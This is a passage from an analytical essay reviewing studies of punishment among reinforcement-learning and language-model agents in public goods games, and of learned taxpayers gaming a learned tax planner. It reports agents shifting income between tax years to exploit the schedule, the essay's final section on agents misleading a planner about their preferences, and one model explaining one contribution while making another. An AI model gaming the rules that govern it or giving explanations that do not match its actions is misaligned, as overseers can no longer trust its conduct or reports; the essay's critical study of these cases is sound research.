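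The second part sets how often and how heavily the agent punishes. The fine is larger for actions with a higher probability. To set the frequency, the agent compares the number of defections in one period with the number in earlier ones. It punishes a defection with a probability of 1 minus the share of past periods in which punishment failed to reduce defection. This rule measures deterrence directly, over a longer period than the immediate rewards cover.

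Tang and colleagues tested the importance of targeting by replacing the trained network with an untrained one. They also tested a version that punished every detected defection, without adjusting the frequency. The total rewards, averaged over five training runs, were as follows:

| | APC | Untrained detector | Fixed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 0.01 | 24.6 |
| Snowdrift | 119.6 | 31.8 | 119.5 |
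| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 0.01 | 19.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 60.6 | 438.8 |

In the snowdrift game, clearing snow benefits everyone but lowers the reward of whoever does it. The stag hunt rewards agents for hunting together instead of alone. In the foraging game, some agents can harvest forbidden berries, which makes ordinary berries less valuable for everyone. Agents with an untrained detector could punish just as much as those with a trained one, but they earned far less in all four games. Adjusting the frequency of punishment made almost no difference because the agents soon learned to avoid being punished, but it did reduce wasted punishment against scripted opponents that never changed.

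The detector also distinguished degrees of defection. In a modified public goods game, agents imposed the full fine for contributing nothing, 79 and 70 percent of it for two partial contributions, and no fine for a full contribution.

Cooperation in the public goods game is weaker evidence of good targeting. With five players, contributing costs a player 0.4 on balance. If each of the other four fines a defector by δ and spares contributors, contributing pays when 4δ exceeds 0.4, so δ only has to exceed 0.1. If contributors receive a fraction *q* of the fines that defectors receive, the condition becomes

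4δ(1 − *q*) > 0.4

Tang and colleagues set δ at 0.7, so contributing would yield a higher payoff than defecting even if contributors were fined almost 86 percent as much as defectors. Fines this heavy can sustain cooperation even when agents target them very poorly.

APC also leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Its agents learn whom to punish, but a formula decides whether they punish, so second-order free riding is impossible. Agents that could choose whether to punish might still stop doing it.

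The detector identifies harm to the punisher, which in these games largely coincides with defection. But an agent can also lower another's reward without breaking any rule, for example by taking an ordinary berry just before the other can reach it. Where agents compete for legitimate gains, such a detector could lead them to punish successful cooperators.

Defectors could also exploit the way an APC agent adjusts how often it punishes. The agent gives up on targets that don't respond, so a defector that ignored punishment for long enough would face less of it. The learning opponents in the experiments became more cooperative instead, but an agent that took into account how its punishers adapt might find it worthwhile to keep defecting until they punished it less.

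### Retaliation among trained agents

There appears to be little evidence on whether trained agents retaliate against their punishers, and the main experiments here could not have detected it. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's simulations, agents saw only the two players' latest moves before deciding whether to punish, so they could not single out an agent that had punished them earlier. APC agents punish by formula, LIO agents can only reward each other, and no agent imposes the penalties on the grid, so there is no punisher to retaliate against. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports tit-for-tat retaliation by language-model agents, but those agents had not learned it through reinforcement learning against each other.

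Retaliation may be hard to learn for the same reason as punishment. The retaliating agent loses reward immediately and benefits only once the punisher has changed its policy and punishes less, so simple learners may seldom discover it. A method that credited agents with the later effects of their penalties, as LIO does for the rewards agents give each other, could help contributors learn to deter free riders, but could also help free riders learn to deter punishers.

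## Whom do language-model agents punish?

A language model can read the rules of a public goods game, so it doesn't have to discover by trial and error that punishment might deter free riders. It has also learned from a lot of human writing about fairness and free riding. It might therefore pick sensible targets in the first round, when a reinforcement learner that starts from scratch is still punishing at random.

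None of the experiments below trained a model on the game, so the agents could adapt only to what their prompts contained. An agent that wastes tokens punishing contributors may correct itself later in the same game, but it will begin the next game with the same tendencies. Whom a prompted model punishes depends on its earlier training and the wording of the prompt, rather than on what earned reward in the game, as it would for a reinforcement learner. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for the stronger models of 2026.

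### The standard game

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, closely copied the 16-city experiment with Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models from Alibaba. The models ranged from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each group consisted of four copies of one model and played with or without the punishment stage.

To see whom the agents punished, Teo estimated how much more punishment an agent received for each extra token it contributed. A positive slope means high contributors received more punishment than low contributors. Teo calls this pattern antisocial, although the slope doesn't account for what the punisher contributed. The last column of the table gives the correlation between the punishment an agent received in one round and the punishment it gave in the next.

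| Model | Final contribution, no punishment | Final contribution, punishment | Change | Slope, all rounds | Slope, round 1 | Retaliation correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
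| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

At every model size, contributions were slightly lower with punishment than without it. The 32B model punished low contributors more than high contributors, but the 1.5B, 7B and 14B models punished high contributors more. In Andrews's analysis of the 16 cities, higher contributors never received significantly more punishment, so these three models seem to have chosen worse targets than the students in any city.

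If Teo measured punishment in points, we can compare the slopes with the four-point condition. Contributing a token costs an agent 0.6 tokens. For the 1.5B agents, it also brought 0.62 more points of punishment, which would remove another 1.86 tokens. For the 32B agents, it reduced punishment by a quarter of a point, which would save 0.75 tokens, more than the contribution cost. Yet the 32B agents contributed slightly less with punishment than without it.

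One possible reason is that the agents knew little about the punishment. The history of earlier rounds that Teo prints lists contributions and earnings but not punishment, so an agent may have had to infer from its earnings that somebody had punished it.

The agents also adjusted little to anything that happened during a game, so punishment was unlikely to deter them. In the human data from St. Gallen, contributions without punishment fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the models' contributions rose slightly on average at every model size. When Teo stated what the other players would contribute, the 32B model gave roughly 0.5 to 0.7 tokens more for each extra token of theirs, much as many people do. In the repeated game, however, its contributions did not decline the way people's do.

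Teo concludes that the agents did not retaliate. The near-zero correlations are weak evidence for this, because the printed prompt for the punishment decision contains no record of punishment received. The first round provides better evidence. High contributors to the 1.5B and 14B models' games received more punishment in that round, before anyone had been punished, so retaliation cannot have started the pattern there. Teo suggests that these agents target the most conspicuous contributor.

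This argument doesn't work for the 7B model. It punished low contributors more heavily in round 1 and started targeting high contributors only later, as one would expect if free riders were retaliating. But 7B agents that had received more punishment punished others slightly less in the next round, which counts against retaliation, as far as the correlation can be trusted.

Teo contrasts the models with people, whose final-round contributions rose by about 12 tokens when punishment was available. But in some of the 16 cities, people's contributions fell slightly with punishment, so a small decline is not unique to language models.

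The results also depend on what the prompt calls the punishment. The contributions in the table match those from a version that called it a deduction. When Teo called it a fee, the 7B model contributed 16.0 tokens in the final round, more than it did without punishment. The 14B model's contributions ranged from 5.9 to 10.7 tokens across the four names tested, a spread more than twice as large as the effect of introducing punishment. The economic cost of punishment was the same under all four names, so it can't explain these differences, although Teo attributes the lower contributions to that cost and not to the wording.

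The slopes also changed substantially with the wording, and Teo says they need replication. The study is a single-author working draft on one model family, and the punishment results have no error margins. The program that read the agents' answers recorded zero punishment for any answer it couldn't interpret, so the agents may have punished more than was recorded.

### Choosing a group with sanctions

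Punishment may be less important when agents can also reward each other. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a game of 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and then contributed up to 20 tokens. The game multiplied each group's contributions by 1.6 and shared them equally among its members. Every agent had another 20 tokens, which members of one group could spend on punishing or rewarding each other. Each token spent took three tokens from another member or gave that member one. The other group allowed neither, so its members kept these tokens.

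Agents could see what the others had done in the last five rounds, but every agent's ID number changed each round, so they couldn't pursue a particular agent. The table's figures for humans come from an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. The reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering.

| | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer |
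|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | Near 0% (final rounds) |
| **Other models** | | | | |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| **Reasoning models** | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
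| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

The reasoning models contributed less than the others, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues suggest that reasoning leads models towards individually rational but collectively harmful strategies. However, the o3-mini agents contributed more at higher reasoning effort settings. The highest setting had only one run, as did o1-preview.

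Every model gave out more rewards than punishments, whereas people did the opposite. Rewards leave the group's total unchanged, because the recipient gains exactly what the giver spends, while each punishment point destroys four tokens. But rewards are a weaker incentive per token spent. In a group of seven, a player who contributes 20 tokens loses a net 15.4. To offset that loss, free riders must expect just over five more punishment points than contributors, or contributors must expect 15.4 more reward tokens than free riders. One Llama agent proposed rewarding everyone equally after all the agents had contributed fully, but equal rewards do not change the incentive to contribute.

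The preference for rewards doesn't show that the models are reluctant to punish free riders. The Llama agents never contributed five tokens or fewer, so there were no free riders to punish. The o1-mini agents often free rode, but well over half of their free riding was in the group where nobody could punish them.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues report how much the agents punished but not whom, and their payoff figures allow a rough check of the amount. Without sanctions, average earnings would be 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token of average contributions. Rewards don't change this average, but each punishment point per agent lowers it by four tokens. Without punishment, the Llama agents should therefore have earned 51.2 tokens a round, but they earned 46.8. If punishment accounts for the whole difference, each agent bought about 1.1 points a round.

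Only 8 percent of the Llama agents' contributions were below 15 tokens. Either agents received about 14 points of punishment each time they contributed that little, or some of the punishment fell on high contributors. The same calculation gives almost no punishment for GPT-4o, but 2.6 points per agent per round for o3-mini at high effort. The o3-mini agents earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 they would have earned if nobody had contributed or punished.

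One o1-mini agent, a moderate contributor, stopped contributing after others punished it. It contributed 10 tokens in the first round and ended the round with about −11 after the punishment. It then moved to the group without sanctions and was still free riding there in round 10. In its second-round explanation, the agent said others had also contributed around 10 tokens, so it was probably not an unusually low contributor. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues chose this case to illustrate how the model behaved, so it doesn't show how often such punishment happened.

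Punishment seems to have done little to sustain cooperation among the Llama agents. They contributed 18.8 tokens when a punishment point removed only one token and 18.5 when a point cost three tokens, almost the same as in the main experiment. Each of these variations had only one run.

The agents also explained their decisions, and GPT-4o classified the explanations. Among the most cooperative models, 31 percent of the explanations for punishments and rewards mentioned avoiding retaliation or punishment. But the explanations may not reflect what produced the decisions. For example, one o1-preview agent explained why it would contribute 20 tokens and then contributed 10.

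### Language models as onlookers

GPT-4o hardly ever punished in the game with two groups, but it punished readily as an onlooker. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025), GPT-4o agents watched a player with 10 dollars share none with someone else. Each agent could pay 2 dollars to take 6 from the selfish player. Without personas in their prompts, all the agents punished, compared with about half of the people in Fehr and Fischbacher's similar experiment.

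Cross and colleagues then gave each agent a background and personality and had it consider what kind of person it was dealing with. With these prompts, 65 percent punished when their next partner would learn of the decision, and 49 percent did when it would stay private. The same model can therefore punish every time or about half the time, depending on the prompt. The player the agents watched was always selfish, so the experiment can't show whether they would also have punished a generous player.

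Cross and colleagues also had GPT-4o agents play a public goods game in which they could gossip about each other and, in one condition, vote to exclude a player from a round. When the agents had only personas and reasoning about other players, adding the option to exclude did not raise contributions significantly above the level with gossip alone. It did when the prompt also asked for the best strategy for long-term earnings. Agents may therefore need a prompt to think about future payoffs before the threat of a sanction affects them.

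In *Outraged AI*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025) varied how unfairly one player divided 30 points with another. An onlooker with 10 points could reduce the divider's earnings to zero, and the number of points the onlooker had to give up to do so varied from 0 to 9. Liu and colleagues compared 1,017 people with 4,068 agents based on GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

The models punished a 16-to-14 division much more than an equal one, but their punishment stayed about the same as the division became more unequal, up to 20 to 10. People punished more as the inequality grew. The models also punished more often than people overall, and the cost of punishing usually deterred them less. GPT-3.5 even punished more often as the cost rose.

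If an onlooker punishes all unequal splits about equally often, a divider has a reason to share equally, but one who isn't going to share equally has no reason to keep 16 points instead of 20. If language models applied the same rule in a public goods game, they would punish someone who contributed 19 tokens about as often as someone who contributed nothing. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and the fair amount may be less obvious in a public goods game.

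Liu and colleagues also found that agents punished more if they first had to report their feelings as numbers, even though the report had no bearing on payoffs. This effect was larger in three of the four models than in people, while o3-mini did not differ from people. Liu and colleagues interpret the effect as evidence that emotion guides the models' decisions. A simpler explanation is that once a model has written down a very negative reaction to a division, punishing is more consistent with that reaction than not punishing.

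### Rules that agents write for themselves

Designers can put rules about punishment in a model's prompt instead of relying on the model's own tendencies. *Internal vs. External* (Niranjani, Kumar and Tan, 2026) compared rules that agents adopted by vote with rules that a search program found in advance. The agents used GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and played a public goods game, a trading game and a game of gathering resources on a grid.

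The public goods game had six agents and 40 rounds. Agents started each round with 10 tokens, and the pot grew by half before they shared it. They could spend up to three tokens on punishment at the one-for-three rate. Every ten rounds, the simulation eliminated the poorest agent.

In the deliberation condition, each agent could propose two rule changes every ten rounds, and the agents decided on them by majority vote without debate. In the other condition, a language model wrote and repeatedly revised sets of rules, and an evolutionary search kept the sets that scored best in simulated games. A set scored higher when agents were wealthier, more of them survived and they spent less on punishment.

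Agents deliberated 30 times, ten in each game, and never proposed paying to punish each other. In 29 of the deliberations, they adopted penalties for an administrator to impose, such as automatic deductions from agents that contributed too little. The simulation had no administrator, so the rules worked only if agents followed them voluntarily. Under the best rules from the search, agents were to contribute all 10 tokens, announce this, and spend one token, the limit per round, on punishing someone who had contributed less.

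In the public goods game, agents scored 0.47 with the evolved rules, 0.38 with the deliberated ones and 0.34 with none. The agents spent nothing on punishment in any public goods run, so the evolved punishment rule can't have helped by punishing anyone, but it may have worked as a threat. In a group of six, an agent that contributes 10 tokens loses 7.5 on balance, while five punishers would remove 15 from a single free rider. If there were two free riders, the other four agents could remove an average of only 6 from each, and free riding would be profitable again. But the instruction to contribute everything might have been enough without the threat. Testing the same rules without the punishment rule would show whether it was.

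The complete absence of punishment is surprising, because eliminating the poorest agent gave the others a reason to make their competitors poorer. But the simulation may have left little room for punishment, because the search program's instructions allow only one action per round and make contributing compulsory.

Niranjani and colleagues suggest that self-governing groups are reluctant to impose sanctions on their own members. Their comparison doesn't isolate this reluctance, because the search program's instructions described the punishment action, while the agents had seen it only in the instructions for playing the game, not in the prompt for proposing rules. The trading game had no punishment action at all, and only the ten public goods deliberations concerned a game with the standard form of costly punishment. Even if each of those deliberations had a one in four chance of producing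 a peer-punishment rule, all ten would still fail to produce one about 6 percent of the time.

The students at Brown had to vote on whether to allow punishment of low contributors, and they came to allow it. Having language-model agents vote on the same question would show whether they reject peer punishment or merely fail to propose it.

Fixed rules can also penalise the wrong agents when the game changes. Niranjani and colleagues kept the evolved rules but lowered the multiplier on contributions to 0.75, so the group lost a quarter of every token contributed. The rules still required agents to contribute everything and to punish anyone who gave less, although withholding tokens now benefited the group. Agents scored 0.48 with these rules, 0.51 with none and 0.54 with rules they had adopted by vote while playing under the new multiplier.

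## How does a single learning agent lower its tax bill?

When a planner taxes agents, they don't have to punish each other, but they still decide what to do and when. The tax they owe usually depends on when their income arrives, and agents appear to have used this to pay less in the first large experiments with taxpayers that learn, in 2020 and 2021.

### An economy with a learned planner

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020) trained four agents and a planner together in a simulated economy. The details here come from their 2021 paper of the same title, in which they revised the simulation.

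The agents move around a grid, gather wood and stone, and sell them to each other for coins. An agent can turn one unit of each into a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill. Its utility rises with the coins it holds and falls with the effort it has spent. Each extra coin adds a little less utility than the one before. Agents with little skill learned to gather and sell materials, while the most skilled learned to buy materials and build.

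An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years. At the start of each year, the planner sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets. Each rate applies only to the part of an agent's income within that bracket. At the end of the year, the simulation collects the tax and shares the revenue equally among the agents. The planner observes prices, past incomes and what each agent owns, but not the agents' skill levels. Its reward is a measure of social welfare, such as equality multiplied by total income.

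The agents first learned to work without taxes. They then faced nearly random tax rates, so they learned to respond to many different schedules before the planner began to optimise its own.

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues reported that agents alternated between years of high and low income. In the episode they show, the most skilled agent earned much more in some years than in others, and paid less tax than if it had earned its average income every year. In 2021, they measured the tax saving over many episodes and attributed the alternation to high-income agents.

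The rules make it easy to shift income between tax years. Each agent can see the current tax rates, its own marginal rate and how much of the year has passed. Taxable income is the change in an agent's coins over the year, so an agent can lower this year's income by buying wood and stone just before the year ends. Building houses with them early in the next year then raises that year's income.

### Why uneven income can lower the tax

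Suppose the tax rate is 50 percent on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 10 percent on anything above that. An agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 50 each year, or 100 in total. If it earns 200 coins in the first year and nothing in the second, it pays 50 on the first 100 coins and 10 on the rest, or 60 in total. The next table compares this schedule with a flat tax and with the same two rates in the opposite order.

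| Income in the two years | 50%, then 10% above 100 | 30% on everything | 10%, then 50% above 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 100 | 100 | 60 | 20 |
| 200 and 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

An agent pays less tax if its income is uneven across years when marginal rates fall with income, and if its income is smooth when they rise. With a flat rate, the timing makes no difference. Moving a coin of income from one year to another saves tax at the marginal rate of the year it leaves and adds tax at the marginal rate of the year it enters. In the first schedule, each coin moved saves 0.5 and costs 0.1, so moving 100 coins lowers the total tax by 40.

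The saving comes at the expense of the other agents. If four agents share the revenue equally and one of them pays 40 coins less in tax, each receives 10 coins less. The agent that shifted its income is 30 coins better off, and the other three are each 10 coins worse off. Since high earners do the shifting, this partly undoes the redistribution the tax was supposed to achieve.

Many schedules have rates that rise over one range and fall over another. In the 2021 experiments, the planner's marginal rates were highest between 39 and 160 coins and lowest from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. An agent that can earn well over 160 coins in a good year therefore gains from uneven income, while one that earns less than 160 even in its best years gains little or nothing.

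This also resolves an apparent contradiction in the 2020 paper. Zheng and colleagues attribute the gaming to lower rates at the top of their planner's schedule, but they also report that it taxed income above 510 coins more heavily than the other tax systems did. Both can be true in practice, because an agent whose income never exceeds 510 coins never pays the top rate.

### How good is the evidence?

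Zheng and colleagues measured gaming by comparing the tax an agent paid with the tax it would have paid on a constant income. When marginal rates fall with income, any variation in income produces a saving by this measure, even if the cause has nothing to do with tax, such as a year in which wood was scarce. Variation cannot produce a saving when marginal rates rise with income, as they do in the version of the United States federal schedule that Zheng and colleagues tested. They reported in 2021 that they saw no such gaming under that schedule, but if they judged this by the tax saved, they would have found the same thing however much incomes varied.

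A better test would compare how much the same agents' incomes vary under falling, flat and rising rates. Another result suggests that agents responded to the brackets. Under the planner's taxes, yearly incomes were between 204 and 510 coins at least 64 percent more often than under the other tax systems, and exceeded 510 coins 92 percent less often. Agents could have done this by timing their income, or simply by working more when the rate was low and stopping when it became high.

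Agents in the simulation also lose unusually little by shifting income. Utility depends on the coins an agent has accumulated, and an agent has no food or rent to pay for during a year without income. The main loss comes from delay, because agents give slightly less weight to later rewards. At the 2021 discount rate, a reward loses about 2 percent of its value if it arrives 10 steps later and 18 percent if it arrives a whole tax year later. Moving income across the boundary between two tax years can take just a few steps.

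Zheng and colleagues say their planner remained effective despite the gaming. Their strongest comparison is with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez, which gives the best tax rates for a single-period economy. The formula uses the distribution of income and the elasticity of income, which is the percentage by which people's income changes when the share they keep after tax changes by 1 percent.

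In 2020, the planner's score for equality multiplied by total income was 16 percent higher than the formula's. In 2021, it was 12 percent higher with four agents and 8.6 percent higher with ten. The 2021 comparison is fairer because the team gave the formula the elasticity that worked best, about 3. In 2020, they had estimated the elasticity from the agents' past incomes and tax rates, a method that gave about 0.87 when they tried it in 2021.

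In these results, the planner did better than the formula even though agents gamed the planner's taxes. Agents gamed the formula's taxes too, so comparing the two doesn't show how much gaming reduced welfare. Measuring that would require a version of the economy in which agents could not move income between years.

### Taxing average income

A planner could remove the gap in the two-year example by taxing average income. If *T*(*z*) is the tax on one year's income *z*, the total tax over *n* years would be

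*n* × *T*(total income ÷ *n*)

This depends only on the total, so timing within the *n* years makes no difference. In the example, each agent averages 100 coins a year and pays 100 over the two years.

Taxing income over two years makes the tax respond more slowly to what agents earn and to what the planner decides. If the planner collects tax once every two years, it can adjust its rates only five times in a ten-year episode. It could instead tax the average of the current and previous year's income every year. An agent that earned 200 coins last year and nothing this year would then still owe 50 coins this year. Half of what an agent earns now would also count towards next year's tax, at rates the planner has not yet announced, so a change in rates would have a weaker immediate effect.

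An agent can also lower its tax under a rolling average by varying its income more slowly. Suppose it repeatedly earns 200 coins a year for two years and then nothing for two years. Its two-year averages are 100, 200, 100 and 0, so under the falling schedule it pays 50 + 60 + 50 + 0 = 160 coins every four years. A steady income of 100 would be taxed 200 coins over the same period, and the uneven income would be taxed only 120 without averaging. Averaging therefore halves the agent's saving from 80 coins to 40 and makes it wait longer for that saving. A longer window would reduce the saving from this cycle further, but would also make the tax respond even more slowly to changes in income.

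If a simulation has a fixed end, half of the income from the last year would count towards a tax bill that is never issued, so agents could save tax by postponing income until then. Learning agents do respond to such endings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes agents in a different simulated economy that spent their wealth just before the episode ended. To remove the incentive to postpone income, the planner would have to settle all outstanding tax in the final year.

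A simpler remedy is to use only flat or rising rates, which remove the gain from uneven income. Rising rates give agents a reason to smooth their income, and restricting the schedule may reduce welfare somewhat. The loss need not be large, since in one of the six settings in the 2021 experiments, the planner's taxes did not score significantly higher than the federal schedule on equality multiplied by total income.

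### Earning less is not gaming

*TaxAI* (Mi, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) simulates a larger economy, with up to 10,000 households and starting conditions based on American survey data. In each period, a household chooses how many hours to work and how much of its money to save rather than spend. A government agent learns how to tax income and wealth, and households also pay a tax on what they spend.

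Mi and colleagues say that their households trained by reinforcement learning evade taxes. Over 300 periods, these households paid less tax and had higher utility than households that acted at random or households that followed a strategy found by a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects strategies. The trained households also tended to work and spend less.

Tax evasion means illegally concealing income, which these households could not do because the simulation taxes their actual earnings. The comparison also gives no sign of tax gaming, which would mean changing the timing, form or appearance of taxed activity. A household that works fewer hours earns less and so owes less. Well-trained households might work less than ones that choose their hours at random even if there were no taxes.

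The households also don't observe the current tax rates. They see the wage, their own wealth and productivity, and average figures for rich and poor households. They can adapt during training to the taxes they usually face, but they can't see a new tax schedule and rearrange their income around it, as agents in the AI Economist can. Measuring how much of their behaviour is a response to tax would require training the same households with all taxes set to zero and comparing the two groups.

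An agent's response to a tax can reduce other agents' incomes even if it isn't gaming. In the 2021 version of the AI Economist, raising the tax rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins led the most skilled agent to buy fewer materials. Prices fell, and the two least skilled agents earned less, although their own incomes were far too low to be taxed at that rate.

Whether earning less is a problem depends on the purpose of the tax. An income tax is meant to raise money, and it raises less when people work less. But a corrective tax has worked if the factory owner from the first section pays less because less waste goes into the river.

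### Hiding income from an auditor

*Using deep Q-learning to understand the tax evasion behavior of risk-averse firms* (Goumagias, Hristu-Varsakelis and Assael, 2018) models a firm in the Greek tax system that decides each year what share of its profits to hide. If the firm is audited, it pays the missing tax and a penalty that grows with the time since the offence. An audit can go back up to five years.

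A simplified version shows what the penalty has to achieve. Suppose a firm hides enough profit to save one euro of tax. If an audit follows, it pays back the euro and a penalty of β euros. If the probability of an audit is *p*, hiding the profit pays on average when

*p* × (1 + β) < 1

If 5 percent of firms face an audit each year and an audit covers only that year, the penalty has to be 19 times the missing tax before hiding stops being profitable. If each tax return stays open to five yearly audits, the chance that at least one catches it rises to about 23 percent, and a penalty of 3.4 times the missing tax is enough. (This ignores the time value of money and the way the Greek penalty grows.) Auditing further back can therefore replace either more audits or much harsher penalties.

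A firm that cares only about its average profit will hide either everything it can or nothing, because the gain and the expected penalty both grow in proportion to the amount hidden. Goumagias and colleagues report that in their earlier work such a firm hid as much as possible under the Greek system of the time. A risk-averse firm, to which a large loss matters more than an equal gain, may prefer to hide only part of its profit. Its best choice also depends on how much it hid in each of the past five years, and there are too many combinations to compute that choice exactly. Goumagias and colleagues therefore used deep Q-learning, in which a neural network learns to estimate the long-run value of each action. The result approximates the best strategy for a self-interested firm in the model and is not evidence of how Greek firms have behaved.

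The model also includes amnesties. Between 1998 and 2006, Greece let firms pay a fee roughly every four or five years to close their past tax returns to audits. The fee in the model is a fixed amount for each year since the firm's last audit or amnesty, up to five. If a firm could be sure of an amnesty before its next audit, it would gain by hiding profit whenever the yearly fee was less than the tax saved. An amnesty raises money immediately, but it also makes evasion safer if firms come to expect more amnesties. Firms that decline are more likely to be audited because fewer firms are left to audit, which gives firms another reason to pay the fee.

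With a 5 percent chance of an audit each year, a program that learns only from experience would be audited once every 20 years on average. As with rare peer punishment, it might therefore learn slowly, or never, that honesty pays better.

### Planners that meet unfamiliar agents

A learned planner sets taxes that suit the agents it trained with, so it may do badly with agents that respond differently. *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents* (Zhao, Trott and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the economy of the AI Economist. It varied the agents' risk aversion, which determines how quickly extra coins lose their value to them. It also varied how strongly training encouraged the agents to keep acting at random.

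The next table gives equality multiplied by total income. The scores are comparable only within a column, because some kinds of agent produce more than others. The original agents had a risk aversion of 0.23.

| Tax policy | Original agents | Risk aversion 0.11 | Risk aversion 0.19 | Risk aversion 0.27 | Noisier | Much noisier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
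| US federal schedule | 335 | 637 | 497 | 150 | 270 | 121 |
| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Planner trained on the original agents | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Planner trained on the agents in that column | 386 | 683 | 543 | 137 | 263 | 135 |
| Robust planner | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

The planner trained on the original agents did well with them and reasonably well with most others. But when risk aversion rose from 0.23 to 0.27, it scored 123, well below the 162 that agents achieved without taxes. The planner trained on the noisiest agents did even worse with the original agents, scoring 104.

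Unfamiliar agents can't fully explain the low score at 0.27. The planner trained on those agents scored 137, also worse than no taxes, so reinforcement learning seems to have found a poor policy there.

The robust planner in the last row trained against agents that act almost in their own interest. The aim is to choose the policy with the best worst-case score across all patterns of behaviour in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by switching to another action. To find bad patterns, Zhao and colleagues rewarded the simulated taxpayers partly for their own utility and partly for lowering the planner's score, adjusting the balance during training so that no agent gave up much more than ε to hurt the planner. A larger ε prepares the planner for a wider range of behaviour, including that of agents whose goals differ somewhat from those it expects.

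Finding the worst pattern is computationally intractable in general. Zhao and colleagues prove that an approximate version is feasible in a class of games called smooth games. For the tax experiment, however, they replaced part of the proven method with ordinary reinforcement learning, so the proof supports the approach but doesn't guarantee the result.

The method helped most where the ordinary planner was weakest, raising its score from 123 to 164 at a risk aversion of 0.27. It lowered the score only slightly with the original agents. The Saez formula did better at a risk aversion of 0.27, scoring 189 against the method's 164, and the specially trained planner did better at 0.11, scoring 683 against 646. These figures contradict the claim by Zhao and colleagues that the method's results are within the margin of error of the best policy for every kind of agent. The fixed federal schedule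 also scored well in several columns of the results table, which suggests that a planner that keeps adjusting its rates loses more when it misjudges its taxpayers.

In 2020, Zheng and colleagues tested one tax schedule from their simulations on people, a harder test than altered programs. Paid online workers in the United States played five-minute games in groups of four. In 51 games, the schedule did about as well as the Saez formula's rates on equality multiplied by total income. In a second set of 60 games, it did better than all the alternatives on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to poorer players.

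This is encouraging, but the team had changed the game in ways that made transfer easier. They removed trading, kept the rates fixed and, because people earned less than the trained agents, divided the bracket limits by three. The human players also blocked each other's access to wood and stone, which the trained agents had not learned to do.

### Larger simulations

These experiments are several years old, but Rawat, writing in March 2026, describes a 2025 follow-up in the TaxAI economy. A government first chooses its policy, and 1,000 taxpayers then learn to respond to it. Rawat compares this with 100 taxpayers in the earlier work, but Mi and colleagues had already reported results for 10,000 households with two of their learning methods. The learned policy produced four times as much output per person as the Saez formula and nineteen times as much as the 2022 federal income tax schedule.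 Gains of that size probably reflect peculiarities of the simulated economy, because no real government could expect them from changing its tax rates.

Rawat also warns that reinforcement learning can settle on a poor policy without any sign that it has done so. So if no agent games the tax in a simulation, the agents may just have failed to find the loophole. Robust training does not fully solve this, because it can prepare a planner only for actions that the simulation allows. Agents in the AI Economist cannot hide income, for example, so a planner trained there is never exposed to taxpayers who do.

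The 2025 method also assumes each taxpayer is too small to affect the economy as a whole. This assumption makes large populations manageable, but it rules out taxpayers who mislead the government about their preferences or act together to change its policy.

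## Can taxed agents act together to weaken or steer the planner?

An agent that shifts income between tax years takes the tax rates as given. If the planner sets rates based on what agents do, agents can also try to change the rates. A single agent can do this by hiding how much it values the taxed activity. When many agents face the same tax, they usually have to act together to change the rates.

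### A planner that learns from behaviour

Suppose an agent earns 10*x* − *x*²/2 per period from doing *x* units of an activity, and the planner wants *x* to be 6. Without a tax, the agent does 10 units and earns 50. With a tax of *t* per unit, it does 10 − *t* units, so a tax of 4 reduces its activity to 6 units and leaves it with 18 after tax.

The planner doesn't know that the agent's untaxed level is 10, so it infers the level from behaviour. Each period, it adds the current tax rate to the activity it observes. This sum equals the agent's untaxed level if the agent maximises only its current earnings. The planner then subtracts 6 from the sum to set the next tax rate. If the agent does 10 units in the first period, the tax becomes 4.

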